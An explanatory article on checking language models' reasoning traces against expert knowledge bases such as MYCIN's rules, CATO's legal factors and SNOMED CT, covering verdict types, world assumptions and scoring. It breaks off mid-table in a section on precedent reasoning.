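# Expert-built knowledge bases as a reference for checking the reasoning of AI models

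## What are expert-built knowledge bases, and why check a model's reasoning against them?

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules about a field, written in a form that a computer program can apply. Chemists, physicians and lawyers have worked with programmers to build them since the 1960s, at first for programs that gave expert advice. Researchers have recently begun using them to check the reasoning of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and a knowledge base gives researchers a fixed reference to check each step against. The idea appeals most in medicine and law, where nobody can prove a diagnosis or an argument like a mathematical theorem, but experts have written down much of how a competent colleague should argue.

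### Rules, factors and ontologies

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, stored its knowledge mostly as if-then rules. Its developers, in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, call it an expert system and divide it into two main parts: the knowledge base, which holds the rules, and the inference engine, which derives conclusions from the rules and the facts of a case. One of the rules, which van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, comes to this in everyday English:

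> If an organism is gram-negative (it does not keep a standard laboratory dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then conclude with certainty 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*, a genus of gut bacteria.

The .6 is a certainty factor, a number that expresses the strength of belief in a statement, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The facts of the case carry certainty factors too. The program takes the lowest value among the rule's three conditions and, if it is below 1, weakens the conclusion accordingly. Shortliffe gives rules of other strengths in *Details of the Consultation System*. If the unidentified gram-negative rod is aerobic instead, the program concludes with certainty .8 that it belongs to a different group, the enterobacteriaceae. Another rule excludes five antibiotics, including vancomycin, with certainty 1 for a patient with meningitis. *The Problem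 of Evaluation*, a later chapter from the project, reports that two members of the group varied the certainty factors widely and MYCIN's decisions hardly changed.

To identify an organism, the program retrieved the rules that drew conclusions about identity and worked backwards through their conditions. When a fact was missing, it looked for other rules that could supply it or asked the physician. A physician who doubted a conclusion could ask how the program had reached it and see the rules involved. Such systems later became attractive as a reference because every conclusion comes with the named rules that produced it.

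Lawyers who argue from precedent rarely have crisp rules to apply, so researchers in AI and law describe cases by factors. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define a factor as a stereotyped pattern of facts that tends to favour either the plaintiff or the defendant. In trade secret law, for example, "the plaintiff adopted security measures" favours the plaintiff. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, use this factor in their running example, a real dispute in which a bartender, Tony Mason, sued the Jack Daniel's distillery over a promotion for a cocktail he had invented. Three factors favoured Mason: he had taken security measures, the product was unique, and the other side knew the recipe was confidential. Two favoured the distillery, since Mason had disclosed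 the recipe in negotiations and a competitor could have worked it out from the drink. The jury found for Mason and awarded him one dollar. Neither a single factor nor a count of factors decides a case, but factors give a program a way to compare a new case with an old one.

An ontology is a formal catalogue of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, is an international catalogue of clinical terms that hospitals use in electronic records. In it, viral pneumonia is a kind of infectious pneumonia, which is a kind of pneumonia, which is a kind of lung disease. It also records other sorts of relations. In an example from SNOMED International, which maintains the catalogue, bacterial pneumonia has "bacteria" as its causative agent, and a user can narrow this to one species. A program can follow the links and conclude that a patient with viral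 pneumonia has a lung disease, although no one entered that in the patient's record. But it cannot work out from these links how likely viral pneumonia is in a patient with a cough, which is the kind of question MYCIN's rules were written for.

### From giving advice to checking it

Medicine used if-then rules long before computers existed. MYCIN's developers point to Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that pair symptoms with prognoses. In AI, expert-built knowledge bases began with DENDRAL, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It relied more on specialised chemical knowledge than on general problem-solving methods. MYCIN applied the same approach to medicine and grew from 200 rules to almost 500 by 1978. Expert systems then spread through industry and research in the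 1980s. In law, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that used earlier trade-secret cases to argue for and against each side. Ashley and Vincent Aleven followed it with CATO, which introduced factors and a hierarchy linking them to broader legal concerns. The medical catalogues developed separately. SNOMED began in 1965 as a list of terms for pathologists, merged with a British collection in 1999, and contained more than 350,000 concepts by 2020.

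Neural networks, which learn from data without hand-written rules, later displaced expert systems at the centre of AI research. The stores of knowledge survived, and in the 2020s researchers began using them to test the new systems. Zhang and colleagues generated test cases from CATO's factors and graded six language models on them. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) applies the rules medical experts use to judge how trustworthy clinical trials are. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, instead had language models draft knowledge bases in Prolog, a logic programming language, for human experts to correct. Of 250 drafted facts that they checked, 99.2 percent were right. A knowledge base of this kind takes little work to produce, but it is a weaker reference for testing language models, because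 any mistake the experts overlook came from a language model.

### Right answers, wrong steps

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace is the text in which a model sets out its steps before it answers. Researchers split it into steps at sentence or paragraph breaks, or have another model split it. Answer grading means comparing only the final answer with a key, while step grading means judging each step.

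Suppose an exam question describes a gram-negative rod in a patient's blood and offers three candidates: streptococcus, staphylococcus and bacteroides. A model reasons that the first two are round, that bacteroides is a gram-negative rod that needs oxygen to grow, and that the answer must be bacteroides. The answer earns full marks, but bacteroides is anaerobic, and a laboratory that relied on the model's reasoning would try to grow the sample in air and find nothing. Lee and Hockenmaier list several qualities a grader can look for in a step, including whether it agrees with the information in the query and whether it follows from the earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them. The claim about oxygen contradicts neither the query nor the earlier steps, so a grader needs outside knowledge to catch it. MYCIN's knowledge base contained the correct fact, so comparing the step with it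 would expose the error.

Errors of this kind are common enough to matter. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training. The models had to give a one-sentence clinical reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and a larger model compared these reasons with physicians' commentary. Depending on the model, 13 to 38 percent of the correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. The models' confidence in those answers did not indicate the problem. However, the grader also marked reasons as unsound when they were merely too vague. The models were also small ones from 2025, with 8 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the rates may not apply to larger systems.

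Other work also finds that models can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95 percent of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68 percent of its reasoning traces. The problem also appears outside medicine. Lee and Hockenmaier report a test on olympiad-level mathematics in which the share of correct answers with flawed traces reached 51.8 percent.

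### Who should grade the steps?

Human experts are the obvious graders, but the MYCIN project found early on that they can be slow and often disagree. For its second evaluation, the team paid ten specialists a small fee to assess the program's advice on 15 patients, and some took more than twelve months to return the forms. The third evaluation used a shorter form and eight judges, who rated treatments without knowing whether a person or the program had proposed them. On average, two of these experts disagreed 40% of the time about whether a treatment was acceptable. People can also label many reasoning steps to train an automatic grader. *EvalQReason* (2026) describes one such effort that used more than 800,000 human annotations, and notes that graders of this type struggle outside the mathematics problems they were trained on.

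Using a second language model as the grader is far cheaper, and sometimes it works well. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations such as risk scores based on laboratory values, a model separately graded the choice of formula, the extraction of the patient's data, the arithmetic and the final answer. Its verdicts matched those of expert annotators in 78 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the kind of error, and came closer to the experts' verdicts than those of non-experts did. It also caught a response that reached the correct value through several invented intermediate steps. But these calculations are easier to grade than other kinds of reasoning because each answer has a published formula behind it. In other areas, the grader may repeat the errors of the model it grades because both learned from much the same text. If both learned the false claim that bacteroides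 needs oxygen, the grader will accept a step that relies on it. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model judging a long chain of reasoning in one pass tends to miss local flaws, so they break the chain into smaller units.

Proof checkers and unit tests have neither problem. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Both are exact about what they test, but they only work for mathematics and software, so they cannot establish, for example, that a cough and a fever make pneumonia likely.

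Knowledge bases bring some of that exactness to fields without proofs. Their contents are explicit, so a critic can read the rule behind a verdict and dispute it. Their verdicts are also repeatable. Zhang and colleagues apply the rules with a deterministic program, so the same pair of cases always yields the same verdict, whereas the human judges who evaluated MYCIN sometimes marked identical treatments differently for the same patient. However, a knowledge base doesn't cover whatever its builders left out, and a person or another model usually has to match the free text of a trace to its entries.

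Explicit rules can also help locate a fault. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* tests how models assess risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a clinical trial distorted its result. Models answered narrow questions about each trial, and the experts' rules turned the answers into a risk rating. The benchmark compares this rating with the one the same model gave directly. For Qwen3 32B, an open model, the rules raised overall accuracy from 35 to 58 percent, though they brought no gain in one of the five areas of assessment. The paper concludes that the main weakness is in deriving the overall rating from the separate answers. That seems right but incomplete, because 42 percent of this model's ratings were still wrong when the rules did the deduction, which suggests that many of the separate answers were faulty too. A grader who saw only the final rating could not have distinguished the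 two problems.

### What "ground truth" means here

Researchers often call the knowledge base's answer the "ground truth". Zhang and colleagues use the term to mean what the formal rules yield for a given pair of cases, though a judge might not agree. Prakken and colleagues observe that Aleven built CATO's hierarchy up from the basic factors and that one could in principle construct a different hierarchy. The same legal reasoning might then be graded differently.

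MYCIN's developers faced this difficulty when they looked for a standard to judge their program by. They chose expert opinion, and counted MYCIN's advice as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. They decided against using the organism that eventually grew in the laboratory, because it might be a rare one that no reasonable physician would have suspected. They also decided against using the patient's recovery, because some patients die under the best available treatment and others improve under the wrong one.

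Experts disagree with one another. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues set aside 15 of 123 examination questions with suitable commentary because the commenting physician's answer did not match the official key. Expert opinion also changes over time. Physicians now commonly give vancomycin, alongside another antibiotic, when they suspect bacterial meningitis. A model that recommended it today would follow current practice but contradict the rule that MYCIN's experts wrote in the 1970s and gave a certainty of 1. A failed check therefore shows that the model disagrees with a particular group of experts at a particular date, and someone still has to look at the case to find out which of them is wrong.

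## How does a check against a knowledge base work, step by step?

To check a reasoning trace, researchers describe the case in the knowledge base's terms, split the trace into claims and link each claim to the matching entries. An inference engine then applies the rules to the case, and a program compares the resulting conclusions with the model's claims and computes a score. Mistakes can happen at every stage, and a small invented case makes it easier to see where.

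A patient develops an infection after a bowel operation. The laboratory finds a gram-negative, rod-shaped, anaerobic organism. The patient also takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The knowledge base has four rules, and unlike most of MYCIN's they hold with certainty:

1. If an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, it is *Bacteroides*.
2. If an organism is anaerobic, it does not grow in air.
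3. If the organism is *Bacteroides*, the patient should receive metronidazole, an antibiotic.
4. If a patient who takes warfarin should receive metronidazole, the patient's clotting needs closer monitoring.

A model reads the case and reasons in five steps. The organism is an anaerobic, gram-negative rod. It is therefore *Bacteroides*. The laboratory can grow more of it in air. Because *Bacteroides* lives in the gut, it probably came from the bowel operation. The patient should receive metronidazole.

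### From prose to logic

The checker first records the facts that the rules can use: the organism's stain, shape and reaction to oxygen, and the patient's use of warfarin. None of the four rules involves surgery, so the checker leaves out the bowel operation.

The invented trace splits into five claims, but real traces also contain plans, doubts and asides that assert nothing. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing errors in reasoning traces, uses GPT-5 to filter out instructions, opinions and hedging, and keep only statements that outside sources or logic could confirm or refute. Fang and colleagues point out that splitting a trace into very small units lets a checker locate an error exactly, but that in informal prose it is often unclear which earlier claims a small unit depends on. Whole paragraphs are easier to handle reliably, but a paragraph can contain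 both a supported claim and a contradicted one, so a checker that applies rules usually needs the smaller units.

The next step is linking the model's wording to the knowledge base. The name *Bacteroides* is easy to match, but the model might express the claim about air as "aerobic culture" or "ordinary incubation", and the linker has to connect these phrases to rule 2. If it doesn't, the check misses the model's mistake.
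Missing a synonym in a correct claim also causes an error, because the check then counts a good step as a bad one.

The inference engine can now derive everything that follows from the facts and look for the model's claims among the results. In the invented case, it derives four conclusions: the organism is *Bacteroides*, it does not grow in air, the patient should receive metronidazole, and the patient's clotting needs closer monitoring. *PCRLLM* (2025) describes a grader of this kind, which generates all possible conclusions of a step and finds the one closest to what the model wrote.

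When there are too many conclusions to list, a program can test one claim at a time. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by refutation. Its program adds the negation of the claim to the premises, then runs a solver, which determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they cannot, the claim follows from the premises. Because every claim follows from premises that contradict one another, *LogicTrack* also checks that the premises are consistent.

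### Supported, contradicted or not covered

Let K stand for the knowledge base together with the facts of the case, and c for a claim. The sign ⊨ means "logically implies", and ¬ means "not". There are three possible verdicts:

- **Supported:** K ⊨ c.
- **Contradicted:** K ⊨ ¬c.
- **Not covered:** K implies neither c nor ¬c.

The model's description of the organism matches the recorded facts, and its claims about *Bacteroides* and metronidazole follow from rules 1 and 3. Its claim about growth in air contradicts rule 2. A surgeon would probably agree with the model's claim that the infection came from the operation, but no rule concerns the source of an infection, so the verdict on that claim is "not covered".

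A checker can only find a contradiction if the knowledge base rules something out, as rule 2 does. Many ontologies rule out very little. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) uses EL, a simple logic common in biomedical ontologies. As the paper defines it, EL has no way to write "not". A knowledge base written only in EL can therefore support the claim that viral pneumonia is a lung disease, but it can't contradict the claim that viral pneumonia is a bone disease.

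Working systems also need verdicts for text they cannot process. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial service that compares chatbot answers with a company's rules. Its results include VALID, INVALID and SATISFIABLE. SATISFIABLE means the answer could be true or false, depending on conditions it leaves out. Another result, NO_TRANSLATIONS, marks text the service could not put into logic. A VALID result applies only to the parts the service translated. In one of AWS's examples, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim might pass if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake.

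A claim that the knowledge base supports can still mislead readers. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that when people read a sound conclusion, they routinely infer things that its premises do not support. For example, if every patient in a trial recovered, it follows that some patients recovered, but most readers would take "some patients recovered" to mean that others did not.

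### Closed and open worlds

How to score the claim about the operation depends on an assumption about the knowledge base. The closed-world assumption treats anything the engine cannot derive as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Prolog programs usually make the closed-world assumption, and OWL, a standard language for writing ontologies, makes the open-world one. The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, because if it lists no train at 9:15, there is none. It usually doesn't suit a patient's record, which may omit a penicillin allergy that the patient has.

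How a check treats missing evidence can considerably change a model's measured error rate. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopaedic claims by language models against written evidence, and instructs the checking model to answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. According to the paper, a naive judge without this rule treats missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the measured rate of false claims.

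Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, generate multiple-choice questions from ontologies. Some of the wrong answers are statements that the ontology neither implies nor excludes. For example, their materials ontology defines a grain boundary, the surface where two crystals meet, as having exactly two crystals as members. Replacing "crystals" with "alloy crystals" gives a possible wrong answer, although the ontology doesn't exclude it and it would presumably be true of a boundary inside an alloy. Marking it wrong is fair if the question asks what the ontology implies about every grain boundary, but unfair if the model is describing one particular sample.

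The closed-world assumption is safest when the researchers wrote the case themselves. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) have models argue about invented trade-secret cases, each with a complete list of factors. They treat any additional factor in an argument as made up, which is reasonable because an invented case has no facts beyond the list. However, GPT-4.1 extracts the factors from the arguments, and if it misreads an argument, the model under test can appear to have made up a factor.

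### Scoring the trace

The table shows the verdicts on the invented trace under each assumption.

| Step in the trace | Result of the check | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organism is an anaerobic, gram-negative rod | Matches the facts | Supported | Correct |
| It is *Bacteroides* | Follows from rule 1 | Supported | Correct |
| The laboratory can grow it in air | Contradicts rule 2 | Contradicted | Wrong |
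| It probably came from the bowel operation | No rule applies | Not covered | Wrong |
| The patient should receive metronidazole | Follows from rules 1 and 3 | Supported | Correct |

Researchers can turn such verdicts into a score in several ways:

- **Exact match** = 1 if the trace is identical to the reference, and 0 otherwise.
- **Precision** = supported steps ÷ steps counted as either right or wrong.
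- **Recall** = reference conclusions that appear in the trace ÷ all reference conclusions.
- **Whole-chain correctness** = 1 if every step passes, and 0 otherwise.

Under the closed-world assumption, the trace's precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Under the open-world assumption, the step about surgery does not count, and precision rises to 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is 2/4, or 0.50, because the trace contains only two of the engine's four conclusions. One of the missing conclusions is the warning about clotting. Its omission is arguably the most serious fault in the trace, but precision does not measure omissions. Exact match and whole-chain correctness are both 0. If the model had left out the false claim about air, the trace would pass as a whole chain under the open-world assumption, but it would still fail under the closed-world assumption, solely because of the sensible step about surgery.

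As a compromise between these extremes, Hu and colleagues give an undecided step partial credit, a fixed value between 0 and 1, because a step may be right even if the solver can't settle it. With credit of 0.5, the invented trace would score 3.5/5, or 0.70. Yang and colleagues are stricter about how steps depend on each other, counting a step as correct only if it follows from its premises and each premise was given or comes from a step that already passed. Under this rule, a model that misidentified the organism would also lose credit for any treatment it derived from that mistake, even if it recommended the right drug.

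Whole-chain scores are very sensitive to the checker's own errors. If a trace has eight steps and the linker reads each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it reads the whole chain correctly with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent, however well the model reasoned. At 0.99 per step the figure is 92 percent, and at 0.90 it is 43 percent. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a linker that misreads a term once will probably misread it again, and some misreadings don't change the verdict. Still, a linker that looks accurate on single claims may be too unreliable for judging long chains.

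### Generated cases, linked text and formal translation

Generating the test cases from the knowledge base avoids much of the linking. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) built questions from small artificial worlds written in logic, so they could convert a model's reasoning back into formal proofs. They found that the models of the time usually made valid individual deductions but had trouble choosing among several valid next steps.

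Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to real ontologies. They select 350 conclusions that follow from SNOMED CT and 70 from each of two others. For each conclusion, they find the smallest set of axioms (the ontology's formal statements) that implies it and mix in irrelevant ones. The model has to pick out the axioms it needs, simplify them and derive the conclusion step by step in a fixed format. A conclusion can have several valid proofs, so they take the irrelevant axioms from outside all of them to leave only one correct selection. Performance fell by up to 47 percent with a lot of irrelevant material and by up to 38 percent when necessary premises were missing.

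Generated cases have their own sources of error. Any mistake in the knowledge base becomes part of the answer key, and a model that ignores the required format may lose marks for good reasoning. The wording of the questions can also introduce errors. Vaidya and colleagues first convert formulas to English with fixed patterns, which can produce awkward phrases such as "something that member of crystal". They then have a language model smooth the result, which could change the meaning. A more basic limitation is that questions about axioms do not much resemble a doctor's notes or a client's account of a dispute.

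To check reasoning about real documents, researchers usually have another program or model map free text to the knowledge base. This is difficult. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three general models hospital discharge summaries with the exact phrases to link already marked, and asked for the SNOMED CT code of each phrase from memory. GPT-5.2 chose the right code 30 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 39 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 45 percent. Between 14 and 19 percent of the codes did not exist. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and they acknowledge that their relabelling of the test data favours it. In a separate test, the models found the phrases themselves and chose from five retrieved candidates for each. This almost eliminated invented codes, but only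 16 to 20 percent of the resulting links were right.

Specialised linkers have different problems. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) tested MetaMap and scispaCy, two common linkers for UMLS, a collection that joins SNOMED CT with many other medical vocabularies. They checked by hand every link the two programs made for 40 answer options from medical exam questions. Only 35.6 percent of MetaMap's links and 46.7 percent of scispaCy's were correct. But many of the others were too general to be useful rather than wrong, and MetaMap found at least one correct concept for each of the 40 options. The linkers usually found the right entry, along with several that a checker should ignore. Results also depend on the version of the knowledge base. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the 2020 release of UMLS with one from 2021, without changing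 how scispaCy finds phrases, the average number of linked concepts per question rose from 57.7 to 71.8. The same trace could therefore receive a different score after an update.

In the remaining approach, formalisation, a language model (sometimes the one under test) translates the reasoning into logic for a solver. This suits contracts and statutes, which consist largely of conditions and consequences. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a benefits question. A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, and Charlie, who was born in 2005, lives with a parent. One step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This follows from the birth year only with the added premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A language model supplies that premise, the solver confirms the step, and another model can judge whether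 the premise is acceptable.

The example also shows how easy it is to get such premises wrong. If the step had instead put Charlie's age at "at most 15", the correct verdict would be "not covered", because the premise sets only an upper limit of 18 and a ten-year-old Charlie would satisfy both statements. Feng and colleagues write that the premise would contradict this step, but the solver would also need a lower limit on age to find a contradiction.

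In their experiments, 45.2 percent of traces passed on artificial logic problems, 25.3 percent on biomedical questions and 15.2 percent on tax law, although about 76 to 81 percent of the final answers were correct. When a trace passed, its answer was correct 94, 84 and 87 percent of the time, respectively. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence for the answer, but a failure is only weak evidence against it. Traces failed most often because the program found no adequate premises for a step. The way a model words its steps probably also affects whether they pass. Hu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 answered 79 percent of one set of logic problems correctly, while the solver verified only about 24 percent of its steps. When their system sent failing steps back to the model to rewrite, the share of verified steps rose to 72 percent, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, to 78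 percent.

Translation is a large source of error in this design. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites a study in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 statements perfectly, and adds that mistakes can also occur when a model puts the solver's result back into words. AWS has several models translate the same text and uses their agreement as a measure of confidence, which helps unless they all make the same mistake. If a language model supplies the premises, as in *VeriCoT*, the solver tests whether the reasoning is logically valid given those premises. The check compares the reasoning with expert knowledge only if experts have written or approved the premises.

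### How accurate is a claim-by-claim audit?

Few researchers measure how often their checker is right about individual claims. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for a system that answers legal questions and audits its own answers. The system splits, links and compares in much the same way, but its reference is a set of retrieved legal passages rather than formal rules, so a language model determines whether a claim follows. One copy of a model drafts an answer and cites passages for its claims. Another copy receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited, meaning the citation points to the wrong passage.

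Two annotators with legal training then labelled 148 claims, 37 from each of the system's four labels, without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed on 131 claims, which became the answer key. If the three unfavourable labels count as a single warning, the annotators also faulted 80 percent of the claims the audit flagged (its precision), and the audit flagged 88 percent of the claims they faulted (its recall). The exact label matched theirs only 45.8 percent of the time, so Qian and colleagues recommend treating the labels as advisory.

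The 88 percent recall may overstate how well the audit catches problems. The published figures imply that the annotators found fault with 11 of the 35 claims in the answer key that the audit had passed. Passed claims made up only about a quarter of the sample. If the audit passes most claims in ordinary use, and the same share of passed claims is faulty, it will catch less than 88 percent of the problems. The annotators also judged the claims as the system had split them, so the test could not reveal any claims the system had dropped. The audit did not improve the answers either, because the system released 98.6 percent of its drafts after checking only their structure, regardless of what the audit found.

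Claims about absence are particularly hard to check. In one published example, a draft stated that a contract did not address intellectual property ownership. The audit marked this as unsupported because the cited clause concerned revenue sharing. But no single clause could show that the contract lacks a provision. A reviewer would have to read the whole contract and apply the closed-world assumption.

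## What do legal factor models reveal about how models reason from precedent?

In common-law countries such as the United States, courts generally follow earlier decisions on similar facts. A lawyer who likes the outcome of an earlier case argues that the new case resembles it, and the opponent looks for a difference important enough to justify another result. HYPO and CATO broke such arguments into small steps that a program can carry out, and researchers can use these steps to see where a language model goes wrong. In the main experiment of this kind, models from 2025 listed the differences between two cases perfectly and usually judged a single difference correctly, but they rarely picked out all the important ones. Strict scoring explains only part of that failure.

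### HYPO's dimensions

HYPO compared cases along dimensions, aspects of a dispute that can strengthen or weaken one side's position by degrees. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes three parts of a dimension. The prerequisites determine whether it applies to a case. The focal slot holds the fact that makes the case stronger or weaker, and the range information specifies the direction of the effect. For the dimension about disclosed secrets, the focal slot holds the number of outsiders the plaintiff told, and a higher number weakens the plaintiff's position.

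Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* counts 13 dimensions and 33 stored cases, and notes that some of the dimensions are not sliding scales. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant paid a bribe to get the secret, but without a bribe the dimension doesn't apply and the defendant gains nothing.

In HYPO's three-part arguments, one side cites a precedent, the other side distinguishes it and cites a counterexample, and the first side replies. Ashley and Rissland illustrate this with a real dispute in which Crown Industries accused a competitor of taking its trade secrets. HYPO first cites *Midland-Ross* for the defendant, where the plaintiff lost after disclosing its secrets to outsiders. It then responds for Crown that the company in *Midland-Ross* told 100 outsiders while Crown told only a handful, and it cites *Data General*, where the plaintiff won despite telling 6,000. Finally, it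 replies for the defendant that the people in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, while those in Crown's case had not. The actual court also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

HYPO left the decision to its user. Ashley and Rissland write that in reasoning from cases "there seldom is one right answer", which makes it hard to write an answer key. A grader needs narrower questions that do have one right answer, and CATO made it possible to ask them.

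### CATO's factors and hierarchy

CATO, a tutoring program for law students, replaced HYPO's scales with 26 factors, 13 favoring each side, that are either present or absent. Factors favoring the plaintiff include a nondisclosure agreement (F4), identical products (F18) and the defendant's use of invasive techniques to get the information (F22). Those favoring the defendant include disclosure in negotiations (F1) and independent research (F17). Some factors are easy to confuse. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signals of these factors inside language models, points out that F16 concerns whether someone could reverse-engineer the product, and F25 whether the defendant actually did.

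This simplification removes differences of degree. *Midland-Ross* and Crown's case both receive the factor "secrets disclosed to outsiders" (F10), so the factors can't express HYPO's comparison of 100 people with a handful. If a language model made that argument, a check against CATO's factors could not confirm it, although a judge might well find it persuasive. In *Factors, Issues and Values*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon see compelling reasons to treat the presence of a factor as a matter of degree.

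A list of factors is not enough to reason from precedent. With 13 factors per side, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets for each party, and about 67 million combinations of the two parties' sets. CATO had 148 cases, so most new combinations will have no precedent that settles them, and a program needs some way to treat different factors as equivalent. CATO's hierarchy does this by linking the factors to 11 broader concerns, and those concerns to five issues that a court decides. For example, invasive techniques support the concern that the defendant used questionable means (C111), which supports finding that the defendant obtained the information improperly (issue I110).

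If the plaintiff in a precedent proved bribery and the plaintiff in the new case can prove deception instead, the difference hardly matters, because courts treat both as improper ways to get a secret. Pointing this out is called downplaying the distinction. If nothing in the new case serves the same purpose as the bribery, the opponent can emphasise the distinction. According to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997), CATO's algorithms also block interpretations that other factors strongly contradict.

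The concerns in the middle of the hierarchy have less legal authority than the issues at the top. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, quote Bench-Capon's argument that the issues come from legislation and leading cases, whereas knowledge engineers devised the concerns to describe how judges had reasoned. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of CATO, but they show that such concerns can change what a precedent requires. In their example, Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive in class. Her mother allows her ice cream because behaving at home outweighs misbehaving at school. Her brother Max made his bed but interrupted his teacher. Emma's case settles Max's if the parents reason in terms of "behaved at home" and "misbehaved at school", but not if they consider only the specific things each child did.

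### When is a difference significant?

Zhang and colleagues turned CATO's method of distinguishing cases into exact rules. In these rules, N is the set of factors in the new case, E is the set of factors in the earlier case, w is the side that won the earlier case, and s(f) is the side that factor f favours.

- **Distinction:** a factor f for which either f ∈ E, f ∉ N and s(f) = w, or f ∈ N, f ∉ E and s(f) ≠ w. In words, the earlier winner had a strength that is missing from the new case, or the new case has a strength for the side that lost the earlier one.
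- **Strong and weak paths:** a path is a chain of links from a factor up to a concern or issue. It is strong if every link in it is strong, and weak if any link is weak.
- **Blocking:** a factor g blocks f's support for a concern c if both are in the same case, they favour opposite sides, f's path to c is weak and g's path to c is strong.
- **Effective support:** f effectively supports c if its path to c is strong, or if the path is weak and nothing blocks it.

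The remaining definitions concern a distinction d and the case that lacks it. For any concern or issue c that d supports, A(c) holds if that case contains another factor on d's side that effectively supports c.

- **Emphasising:** a lawyer can emphasise d if ¬A(c) for some c.
- **Downplaying:** a lawyer can downplay d if A(c) for some c.
- **Significant distinction:** d is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and cannot downplay it.

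At any single concern, A(c) is either true or false, so a lawyer can emphasise the distinction there or downplay it, but not both. The distinction d is therefore significant only if A(c) is false at every concern and issue that d supports. A single substitute anywhere above d makes it insignificant, so a model that overlooks one path can misjudge whether d is significant.

In an example from the paper, a company sues a former employee who knew that its information was confidential (F21). The company had taken no security measures (F19) and had waived confidentiality (F23). In the precedent, another company without security measures lost a similar suit. The waiver is not a distinction, because it favours the defendant, who won the precedent, and so gives no reason to decide differently. The employee's knowledge is a distinction, because it favours the company and was absent from the precedent.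 The distinction is significant because F21 supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports the issue of whether there was a confidential relationship, and the earlier plaintiff had nothing on either point.

If the earlier plaintiff had other evidence of a confidential relationship but no evidence of notice, the new plaintiff could still emphasise F21 at the level of notice. But the defendant could downplay it at the level of the relationship, so F21 would no longer count as significant.

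The paper words the downplaying rule in more than one way. Its worked example looks for the substitute in the new case, where F21 itself appears, but the models were instructed to look in the other case. Both versions give the same answer for F21, but they could give different answers elsewhere. The models were given only the instructions, so an answer key based on any other version would mark some correct answers wrong. However, the one error that the paper analyses in detail is also an error under the instructions.

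### From listing differences to weighing them

Zhang and colleagues posted their study in October 2025 and presented it in March 2026. For each of three tasks, they generated 253 pairs of cases with four factors per case. A deterministic program, the solver, applied the rules to produce the answer key. The models had to list all the distinctions in the first task, judge the role of one given distinction in the second, and find all the significant distinctions in the third. For the tasks that needed the hierarchy, the models received it as a text diagram. The instructions contained the definitions, a procedure and a worked example.

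Every model listed the distinctions correctly in all 253 pairs. The table gives the other scores. It also shows the share of complete lists a model would get right if it judged four distinctions independently, each with the same accuracy as a single distinction.

| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions | Expected for four distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% | 72% |
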